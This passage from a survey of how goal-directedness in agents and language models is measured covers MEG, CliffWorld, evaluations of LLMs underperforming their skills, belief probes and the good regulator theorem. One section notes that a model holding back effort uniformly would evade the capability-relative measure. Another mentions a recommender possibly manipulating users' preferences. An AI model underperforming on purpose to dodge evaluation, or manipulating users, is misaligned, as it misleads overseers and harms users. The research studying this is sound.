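Here *p*_β(move) is the probability that the soft-optimal policy assigns to the system's actual move, and the sum covers all its moves. The table shows how the expression in the formula changes with β for two mice when the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

| β | Mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time | Mouse that always heads for the cheese |
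|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| ∞ | −∞ | 0.69 |

The first mouse's score peaks at 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). At β = 2, the forecast is worse than a coin toss, because it gives the mouse's mistakes a very low probability and each mistake lowers the score sharply. The second mouse makes no mistakes, so its score keeps rising towards 0.69 as β increases. A computer can find the peak by raising β whenever the system gets more utility than the forecast predicts, and lowering it whenever the system gets less.

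Choosing β separately for each system also makes the score independent of the utility scale. If we always used β = 1, doubling the utilities would have the same effect as moving to β = 2 in the table. The first mouse's score would drop from 0.17 to −0.13 even though its behaviour was the same. With MEG, β halves when the utilities double, so the score is unchanged.

Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either. A mouse that runs away from the cheese four times in five therefore scores 0.19 for wanting cheese, the same as one that runs towards it as often. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. That change would be sensible if we want to know whether the mouse is after the cheese,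 rather than whether it cares about the cheese one way or the other.

The maximum score grows with the number of choices. It is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 6.93 for ten such choices. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger task gives more opportunity to observe evidence of a goal. But a system that scores higher on a larger task is not necessarily more goal-directed than one that scores lower on a smaller task.

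### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing it one square up. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

They calculated two scores for each policy, the first using the environment's actual rewards. For the second, they used a small neural network to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy. An observer would need the second method for, say, a recommendation system that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way.

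In the first experiment, they varied how often the policy departed from the best move.

| Rate of random moves | Actual reward | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become random. But the network's utility function predicts the better policies far more accurately than the actual reward does. One likely reason is that these policies make random moves equally often everywhere, even beside the cliff, whereas a soft-optimal policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If so, a system's score can fall because of the kind of mistakes it makes, as well as the number.

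In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues always used an optimal policy but made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to as many as four along the top row and the last column.

| Length of goal region | Actual reward | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward drops by more than half between lengths 1 and 3, then rises slightly. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The network's score hardly changes, because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest part of the region, and a utility function that rewards only that part predicts this behaviour better than the actual reward does. The goal that scores highest can therefore be narrower than the one the policy was built to pursue.

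At length 1, the network scored lower than the actual reward, so it had evidently not found the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search may get stuck in this way, so the second score is only a lower bound on the true value.

### Variables and situations

The clockwork mouse, which always turns right, scores zero when the goal is cheese. If the utility function instead depends on where the mouse ends up, the goal of being on the right predicts every move and scores the full 0.69. Orseau and colleagues could compare this explanation with a device that always turns right. MEG compares it only with chance, so any regular habit looks goal-directed if the observer chooses the right variable.

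At the extreme, every policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because we can suppose that it wants to do exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative. An observer can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out the variable that the system's goal is about. A low score then shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

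They also prove that if a system's actions affect an end only through some means, its score for the means must be at least as high as its score for the end. Suppose a mouse's moves affect its hunger only by affecting whether it gets the cheese. Some utility function over getting the cheese will then predict its moves at least as well as any utility function over hunger. This is useful for early warning, since a system that is pursuing a result next week must also look goal-directed towards whatever it needs tomorrow. But it means that we can't use the higher score to tell an ultimate goal from a step towards it.

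A system's score also depends on the situations it encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also testing a system under interventions, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues do in their method for identifying agents. These tests would help distinguish a goal the system really has, which should still predict its behaviour when circumstances change, from one that merely happened to fit. They would also bring a behavioural-fit measure closer to the outcome-robustness family.

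### Learning to recognise goal-directed policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that would be easier to compute. They consider two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does. If both methods are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives an 80 per cent probability that a policy came from the second, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

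They trained classifiers on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose an action that left it in the same state, which optimal policies tend to avoid. They also tried drawing the more goal-directed policies from "sparse" reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places and so should favour policies that account for distant rewards.

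For language models, they replaced sparse rewards with sparse training. They trained copies of the open model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using the error on one randomly chosen word-piece per answer, on ten, or on all of them. They then applied a classifier to the models' activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers. The classifier correctly ranked models trained on a different set of mathematics problems from sparsest to densest training. This shows that the training method leaves a recognisable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because a model trained on one word-piece per answer does not obviously plan further ahead than one trained on all of them.

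### Unable or unwilling

Rohin Shah had complained that Flint's framework could not distinguish someone who can't lock up puppies from someone who won't. He is also one of the researchers behind Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They first estimate how well the model could do, then compare this with how well it does:

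goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to choose two of four blocks to build the tallest tower it can, and the blocks' heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 centimetres. A tower of two blocks chosen at random averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the best two averages 17. If the model's skill at measuring should allow it to reach 16.8 but its towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that was worse at measuring could build lower towers and still score 1, as long as they were as tall as its skill allowed.

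The formula resembles Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, which also subtracts the chance result and divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. Everitt and colleagues don't cite Lee and McShea. They cite Dennett on the importance of goal-directedness, but their formula compares results and doesn't predict individual moves. It is therefore closer to the outcome-robustness family than to MEG, though it uses the model's own ability as the benchmark instead of a perfect result.

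Their tasks all involved three to five blocks, which the model handled by typing commands.

| Task | What the model had to do | What made it demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower of two blocks | Each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10% |
| Cognitive effort | Divide the blocks into two towers of similar height | It had to compare many arrangements |
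| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones, and 20% of replies came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To estimate capability, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For example, they asked a model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made errors of that size but always acted on its best estimate. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks.

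Most of the models performed worse than their skills should have allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement, but no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement.

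The larger tasks produced longer conversations, but this did not fully explain why the models did worse. Everitt and colleagues checked by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better that way. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its performance, but not to the predicted level.

Models that scored high on one task tended to score high on the others. They also tended to take more measurements and to rebuild a tower more often when it kept falling, although the Gemini models were an exception on the tower. This supports the view that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing this properly would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

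The measure can miss a consistent lack of effort. A model that held back equally on the separate skills and on the full task would look less capable but still score 1. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps. This could hide some of the least goal-directed behaviour, though newer models rarely failed in this way. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the model may have learned in training to keep its answers short, and taking one measurement serves that goal well.

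*GDM paper*, a commentary on the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent, and concludes that the test is nearly saturated. The best models are now well ahead of all three. To compare newer models, researchers would need harder tasks that can still be broken into separate skills, so that they can predict how well a model would do if it used those skills fully.

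### Scoring moves against a model's beliefs

Dennett's observer explains a mistake by ascribing a false belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find such beliefs inside a language model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. The model received the whole map as text and chose one move at a time.

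They first tested the model on 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. It made fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger or more maze-like. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than following a habit such as preferring to move right.

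Arghal and colleagues added a key to other grids. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When a key lay on one of two equally good routes, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who considered only the goal in the instructions would count these detours as random errors, but a utility function that also gave some value to keys would predict them.

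Arghal and colleagues looked for beliefs by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was less precise about walls. The researchers used the probe's predictions to reconstruct the map that the model's activations seemed to encode, then worked out the best moves on that map.

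On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a promising way to separate a false belief from a missing goal, but the 58 per cent is less impressive because many moves would be right on a mistaken map by luck. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lie on a shortest route. Across all moves, the reconstructed map also explained the model's behaviour slightly worse than the real one did.

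Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal made the reconstructed maps fit the model's moves better than the real map did, but it also gave each move more chances to count as right. A stronger test would be to change the supposed belief and see whether the model's moves change to match. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues altered a single layer's activations at the points where the probe had read them, and the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, at other points in the text. They therefore leave open whether the model uses the map that the probe found.

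### Whether the scores measure anything objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no behavioural score can be an objective measure of goal-directedness. They begin with cases intended as counterexamples to MEG. In the grid without cheese, they write, every policy is optimal, so under the definition a system is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

But MEG gives such a system zero, because the forecast is no different from chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do score equally, but zero is the lowest score MEG ever gives, so none of them counts as goal-directed towards the cheese.

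Their other two cases fail in the same way. A stone that craves cheese can do only one thing, so no goal can predict its behaviour better than chance, and they accept that MEG may already deal with this case. They are less sure about a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, but MEG is again zero if both directions have the same utility. The mouse could get a positive score only if the observer also cared about something its choice affects, such as how long the fall takes.

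MEG still can't detect a search in the empty grid, but including trials with cheese partly solves this. If half the trials contain cheese and the mouse heads for it four times in five, its average score over all trials is about 0.10. This won't work for scientists looking for an element that doesn't exist, because no trial can include that element.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that watch each other while competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's causal models do not allow. An observer could avoid the loop by modelling each mouse as responding only to the other's previous move, then treating one mouse's policy as part of the other's surroundings. This would miss some of what matters if the second mouse changes its policy when the first one does. Including those changes may be impossibly slow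 to compute, as they argue, but a measure can be objective even if it is hard to compute.

Their argument from granularity is much stronger. The means-and-ends results and the longer goal regions in CliffWorld show that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and that the best fit may not be the goal a designer intended. An observer still has to decide which goals are worth considering, because if we tried every goal and every variable and kept the highest score, every policy that never varies would get the maximum.

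Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that researchers who rely on Dennett must give up objective measurement, since he allowed several intentional interpretations to be equally valid. But he also held that how well the intentional stance would work is an objective matter. Any observer who chooses the cheese as the goal, the two directions and an equal chance of each will get 0.19 for the mouse.

Like a car's speed, a goal-directedness score has no value until we say what it is relative to, but we can still be wrong about it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, gives a similar reply to the worry that goals are only interpretations. It says such measures make "the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives".

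This answers the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but it implies that they don't measure a property the mouse has by itself. It also works better for MEG than for the probability in *Agents and Devices*, which depends on how plausible each observer found the hypotheses beforehand. Two people watching the same triangle could reasonably give the hypotheses different starting probabilities and so disagree about whether it is an agent.

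Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to study goal-directed behaviour by simulating many agents in realistic surroundings and looking for features such as persistence, without ascribing goals to the agents. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But an observer still has to identify which outcome a simulated agent keeps returning to in order to decide whether it is persisting or merely repeating itself.

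## 1970 to 2026: When good regulation justifies talk of beliefs and goals

An observer can score a mouse's moves, or its success, without knowing anything about what is inside the mouse. Some researchers have asked whether we can infer something about the inside from the success. A system that controls its surroundings well may have to contain information about them. If so, we would have a reason to credit it with beliefs even when doing so doesn't help us predict it. The first well-known result of this kind came from cybernetics.

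### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby asked whether the designer of a regulator has to build a model of the system, or whether a model is just one way to regulate it. Using a scheme from Sommerhoff, they called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each state of the system. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, and this function is what they meant by a model.

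The proof describes a regulator by the probability of each response in each state. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes uses one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in probability, would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing any outcome. Doing this for every state gives a regulator that never acts at random.

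Suppose an aircraft is on the left or the right equally often, and a gunner can aim left or right. The table compares four gunners, first with an ordinary shell and then with one so powerful that it destroys the aircraft wherever the gunner aims.

| Gunner's rule | Ordinary shell | Entropy with ordinary shell | Enormous shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at the aircraft | Always hits | 0 bits | Always hits |
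| Aim at the other side | Always misses | 0 bits | Always hits |
| Always aim left | Hits half the time | 1 bit | Always hits |
| Toss a coin | Hits half the time | 1 bit | Always hits |

With the ordinary shell, the first two gunners are optimal, and both have to respond to the aircraft's position. The second is optimal because its outcome never varies. With the enormous shell, all four are optimal. The first three give one response to each position, so they all count as models of the aircraft, including the gunner who always aims left. The gunner who tosses a coin is equally successful but is not a model.

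The theorem therefore supports a much weaker claim than the slogan that every good regulator must be a model. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called these unnecessarily complex. But even the simplest optimal regulator may have a "model" that is the same whatever the system does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem technically states only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. Such a function also makes no predictions, so a gunner could use it to decide where to aim now but not to work out where the aircraft will go next.

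Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment. Their proof doesn't establish this in any interesting sense, because a reflex that never varied would satisfy the theorem wherever it happened to work.

### Internal states as beliefs

A more demanding idea of a model requires it to change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Biehl and Virgo (2022) base a definition of agency on this idea in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets signals about the state of the world but can't see it directly. The agent's rewards depend on that state and on its own actions.

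To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, an observer assigns each of its internal states a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world. The interpretation is consistent if, after every signal, the machine's new internal state stands for the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and if every output is the best action for the machine's current belief.

In one of their examples, a machine stores a number between 0 and 1 and receives one of two signals. If the number is 0.5, the first signal changes it to 0.648 and the second changes it to 0.12. Biehl and Virgo interpret the number as the probability that something hidden is in state A, and not in state B. In the model that they attribute to the machine, its action at 0.5 leaves the hidden thing in A with probability 0.45. The first signal then has a probability of 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B. By Bayes' rule,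 the probability of A after the first signal is

0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

which is the number that the machine moves to. The same calculation gives 0.12 for the second signal.

This test differs from asking whether beliefs and goals help us predict the machine, as Dennett did and as Orseau and colleagues did with their two mixtures. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows exactly how the machine works, so the interpretation need not improve any prediction. An inconsistent interpretation can still help us predict. For example, a mouse that can see the cheese but turns away one time in five is easier to predict if we suppose that it wants cheese. The mouse still fails the test unless we can find beliefs that would make each wrong turn the best choice.

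Consistent beliefs also don't have to be true. Whether a machine has a consistent interpretation depends only on the machine, so its surroundings may be nothing like the world in the interpretation. We could therefore consistently interpret a mouse in an empty grid as searching for cheese that isn't there, whereas MEG gives every mouse in that grid a score of zero.

But consistency alone excludes very little. For any machine whose present state and input determine its next state, we can suppose that the hidden world is a copy of the machine's internal state, that the machine knows this state for certain, and that it earns a reward for whatever output it produces in that state. Its beliefs then update correctly and its outputs are always optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse that wants to make each move it makes is much the same. In both cases we need some further reason to prefer a less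 empty interpretation.

### A thermostat with beliefs

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of this idea to repair the 1970 theorem. In this version, a belief is the set of states that the system has not ruled out, with no probabilities attached.

The observer first chooses a good set, the combined states of the system and its surroundings that count as success. The system is a good regulator if some of these states form a group that the system and its surroundings never leave once inside. Virgo and colleagues call such a group a regulating set.

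Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees or above and on at 19 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. We want the room to stay between 19 and 21. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, it will be on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and then on at 19 again. These four combinations of heater setting and temperature are a regulating set.

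We can now assign beliefs to the thermostat by listing the temperatures that go with each position of its switch. "On" stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 20 or 21. When the heater is on, someone with the first belief would expect 20 or 21 degrees a minute later, and a reading of 21 would narrow this to 21. The thermostat instead switches to "off", which stands for "20 or 21", a less precise belief that is still true. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget in this way, as long as it never rules out a possibility that its earlier belief and the new reading leave open. Every temperature that the thermostat considers possible is one that we want, so according to its own beliefs it is always succeeding.

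They prove that this works for every good regulator, not only the simplest ones. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set in another form. A group of combined states has no exit if and only if the beliefs read off from it update properly. The proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

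The observer chooses which temperatures are acceptable and where the system ends. If we accept any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees, the same thermostat has a larger regulating set, in which "on" can stand for anything from 15 to 24. The definition treats the thermostat and the room almost symmetrically, so we could also call the room a good regulator of the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the system, and compare this to adopting Dennett's intentional stance. They also follow *Real Patterns* in holding that the regularities that make an interpretation possible are real. Their paper draws openly on both Ashby and Dennett.

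A doorstop is a good regulator too. It has only one internal state, so it always has the same belief, that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change as he searches for clues and eliminates suspects. They have no measure of how trivial an interpretation is. Every good regulator has a model in their sense, so having one shows only that a system regulates. The detective differs from the doorstop in how much his beliefs depend on what happens.

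### Changing what actions do

Another difference is that the doorstop would stay where it was if doors worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it won't change if somebody widens the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change the price if it learns that its customers have become more price-sensitive.

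Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows how the mouse's best choice changes with the ice and the position of the cheese.

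| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Best choice | Chance of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | 0.7 |

A mouse that learns about each change and follows this table is an agent. Kenton and colleagues turn the test into a procedure by treating the rule behind each event as a variable. The experimenter changes one rule at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes.

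The procedure can also distinguish ends from means, which MEG cannot do. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every agent and its goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally and be aware of each change. Awareness is hard to check, because a mouse that fails to adapt may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the change.

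The thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, it will switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies are fixed once training ends. A system with a fixed policy could still pass on its own if it had learned to change its behaviour when told that an action now has a different effect. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, use the same definition and exclude the thermostat, but say that language models adapt to some extent because they adjust to what has happened in a conversation.

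The experiment comes from cybernetics and extends the test of changed circumstances that Rosenblueth and Wiener recommended in 1950. The requirement that an agent adapt for a reason comes from Dennett, whom Kenton and colleagues cite for the idea that agents are "moved by reasons". The mouse has to choose differently because it expects a different result, and the proof assumes that it chooses rationally. Kenton and colleagues list cybernetics and the intentional stance among earlier accounts of agency, and present their own account as one that readers may take as an alternative to both or an elaboration of them.

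The test is stricter than the cybernetic one because it changes the effects of the system's actions as well as its situation. An automatic gun that tracks an aircraft passes the cybernetic test. But if somebody crosses the wires so that "left" turns the gun right, its negative feedback becomes positive and it turns away from the aircraft. A human gunner who knew about the wires would steer the other way to stay on target.

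MacDermott and colleagues, who took inspiration from this work, object that nobody has defined which variables count as rules and which as ordinary events. We can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for the rules, and the procedure finds an agent only if we include them. They also describe the procedure as theoretical and say it can't be applied in practice. MEG avoids the first problem by using ordinary causal models, but it doesn't directly test whether the mouse would adapt.

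### What a system must know in order to adapt

A system that adapts successfully to many changes must respond to those that matter and ignore the rest. Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, the behaviour of a system that adapts this well reveals how its surroundings work. They take their idea of an agent from Dennett and from Kenton and colleagues, and describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

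A simple bet shows how the proof works. Suppose that cheese will appear on the right with some unknown probability *q*, and otherwise on the left, and a mouse has to choose a side beforehand. We tell the mouse that, with probability *t*, we will put the cheese on the left whatever happens. A mouse that always makes the best choice will pick the right as long as (1 − *t*)*q* is more than 0.5. If it switches to the left when *t* reaches 0.375, *q* must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

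We can find causes in a similar way. If a bell usually rings before the cheese appears on the right, we can announce that we will ring it ourselves and check whether the mouse's switching point moves. If it doesn't, the bell doesn't affect where the cheese goes. Richens and Everitt show that if we observe an optimal agent's choices under enough of these changes, we can identify every cause of its success and how strongly each one acts. If the agent is only nearly optimal, we get an approximate causal model that may leave out weak causes. The result holds in almost all environments, except those where the effects happen to cancel out exactly.

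The theorem's conditions are demanding, because the agent must do well under every change to every relevant variable and know which change has occurred. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as a diagnosis or a bet. It therefore doesn't apply to a thermostat or to a mouse whose steps change what it can do next, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it to such cases.

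*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that, unlike those in the earlier theorem, act on their surroundings. It also varies the goal instead of the environment. The agent can be given instructions with several steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". Its surroundings have a finite number of states and follow fixed rules, and the agent can see every state and reach any state from any other.

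Suppose a lever delivers cheese with probability 0.8. We ask a mouse to press it ten times, and its first move commits it to getting cheese either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. A mouse that always chooses the likelier option picks "more than 7" (probability 0.68) when *r* is 7, but switches to "at most 8" (probability 0.62) when *r* is 8. An observer who sees this switch, and knows nothing else about the lever, can work out that the lever's probability of delivering cheese is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred presses, a switch at 80 narrows the range to between about 0.79 and 0.80.

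The theorem applies this method to every action in every state, and allows for mistakes. If the agent's chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible for goals of up to *n* steps, we can recover each probability *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a lever with *P* = 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 when *n* is 11 and 0.06 when *n* is 101. So an agent that can carry out longer plans must have more accurate information about what its actions do.

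In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover fairly accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average, and the error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A mouse choosing the lever more likely to give cheese on the next press needs to know only which lever is better, not by how much. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from such choices, even when they are perfect. Similarly, the gunner who always aims left needed no information about the aircraft to succeed at a single simple task.

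They show that agents "contain" a world model, as their title puts it, only in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policy. They don't show that the agent uses such a model to plan, and they explicitly make no claim about what the agent knows. A giant table that listed the right move for every goal and situation, like Block's table of conversations, would contain a world model in this sense, though it never simulated anything.

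The theorem doesn't help us discover a system's goals either, because the experimenter has to set them. Richens and colleagues present it as the complement of inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers the model of the world from behaviour and the goal. They also consider an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The same method then recovers that model, so it could be a way to find the kind of false beliefs that Dennett used to explain mistakes. An observer who used it this way would have to assume that the agent's failures came from its model and not from poor planning.

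*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions. The agent may act partly at random, and needs to do well only on average over a set of test goals. If one bet succeeds with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, an agent whose success rate is within 5 per cent of the best possible can choose the worse bet at most about 9 per cent of the time, so we can still infer from its choices which bet is better. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent could always choose the worse bet and still be within 5 per cent, so we learn much only from tests where the options clearly differ.

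Nayebi also covers agents that can't see everything, a case the 2025 theorem left open. For these agents, we can't generally recover the hidden workings of the world, because different workings may look the same to the agent. But if two past sequences of events call for clearly different predictions, an agent that does well on tests of those predictions must tell the two apart. Suppose a mouse has seen cheese go behind one of two identical doors. If it reliably picks the correct door later, something in it must still differ according to which door it saw. If we never test it on the doors, its success at other tasks gives us no reason to think that it remembers.

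## Which intuitions about purpose each family kept and lost

Even when a mouse makes only one choice, between left and right, the two families of measures can disagree about how goal-directed it is, and they can agree about two mice that want opposite things.

### Five cases with one piece of cheese

Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which then moves left or right. As in MacDermott and colleagues' example, getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict the mouse's moves from this goal. For the other family, we can use the success rate, the share of trials in which the mouse gets the cheese.

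If the mouse knows where the cheese is and its move determines whether it gets it, then changing β can give "towards the cheese" any probability *p* from 0 to 1. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese in a share *s* of trials,

MEG = max over *p* of [*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)] + ln 2

The best forecast always has *p* equal to *s*, and a term multiplied by zero counts as zero.

A mouse that tracks the cheese has *s* = 1, so its MEG is ln 1 + ln 2 = 0.69. Its success rate is 100 per cent.

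A mouse that always goes right gets the same two scores if the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is on the left and right equally often, *s* is 0.5 and the best forecast gives each direction a probability of 0.5. MEG is then 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 + ln 2 = 0, and the success rate is 50 per cent.

A mouse that avoids cheese has *s* = 0. The best forecast assigns probability 1 to moving away, so MEG is again ln 1 + ln 2 = 0.69, but the success rate is 0.

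If a moving floor carries any mouse to the cheese whichever way it turns, both moves have a utility of +1. A soft-optimal policy then gives each move a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^β) = 0.5, whatever β is. MEG is therefore ln 0.5 + ln 2 = 0, even though the success rate is 100 per cent.

In the last case, a mouse wants cheese but can detect it only by smell, and somebody has piped the smell to the opposite side. The mouse follows the smell, so it always moves away from the cheese. Its *s* is 0, so it gets the same scores as the mouse that avoids cheese.

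| Mouse | Moves towards cheese | MEG | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 100% |
| Always goes right, cheese always on the right | 100% | 0.69 | 100% |
| Always goes right, cheese on either side | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |
| Any mouse on the moving floor | Any share | 0 | 100% |
| Seeks the cheese but follows a reversed smell | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |

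MEG distinguishes the tracker from a mouse on the moving floor, and the success rate distinguishes it from the avoider. But some pairs of mice get the same scores on both measures. If the cheese is on the right in 80 per cent of trials, a mouse that always goes right has a success rate of 80 per cent and a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that tracks the cheese but makes a random mistake one time in five gets the same scores. We could tell them apart by checking when they fail, because the first mouse fails only when the cheese is on the left.

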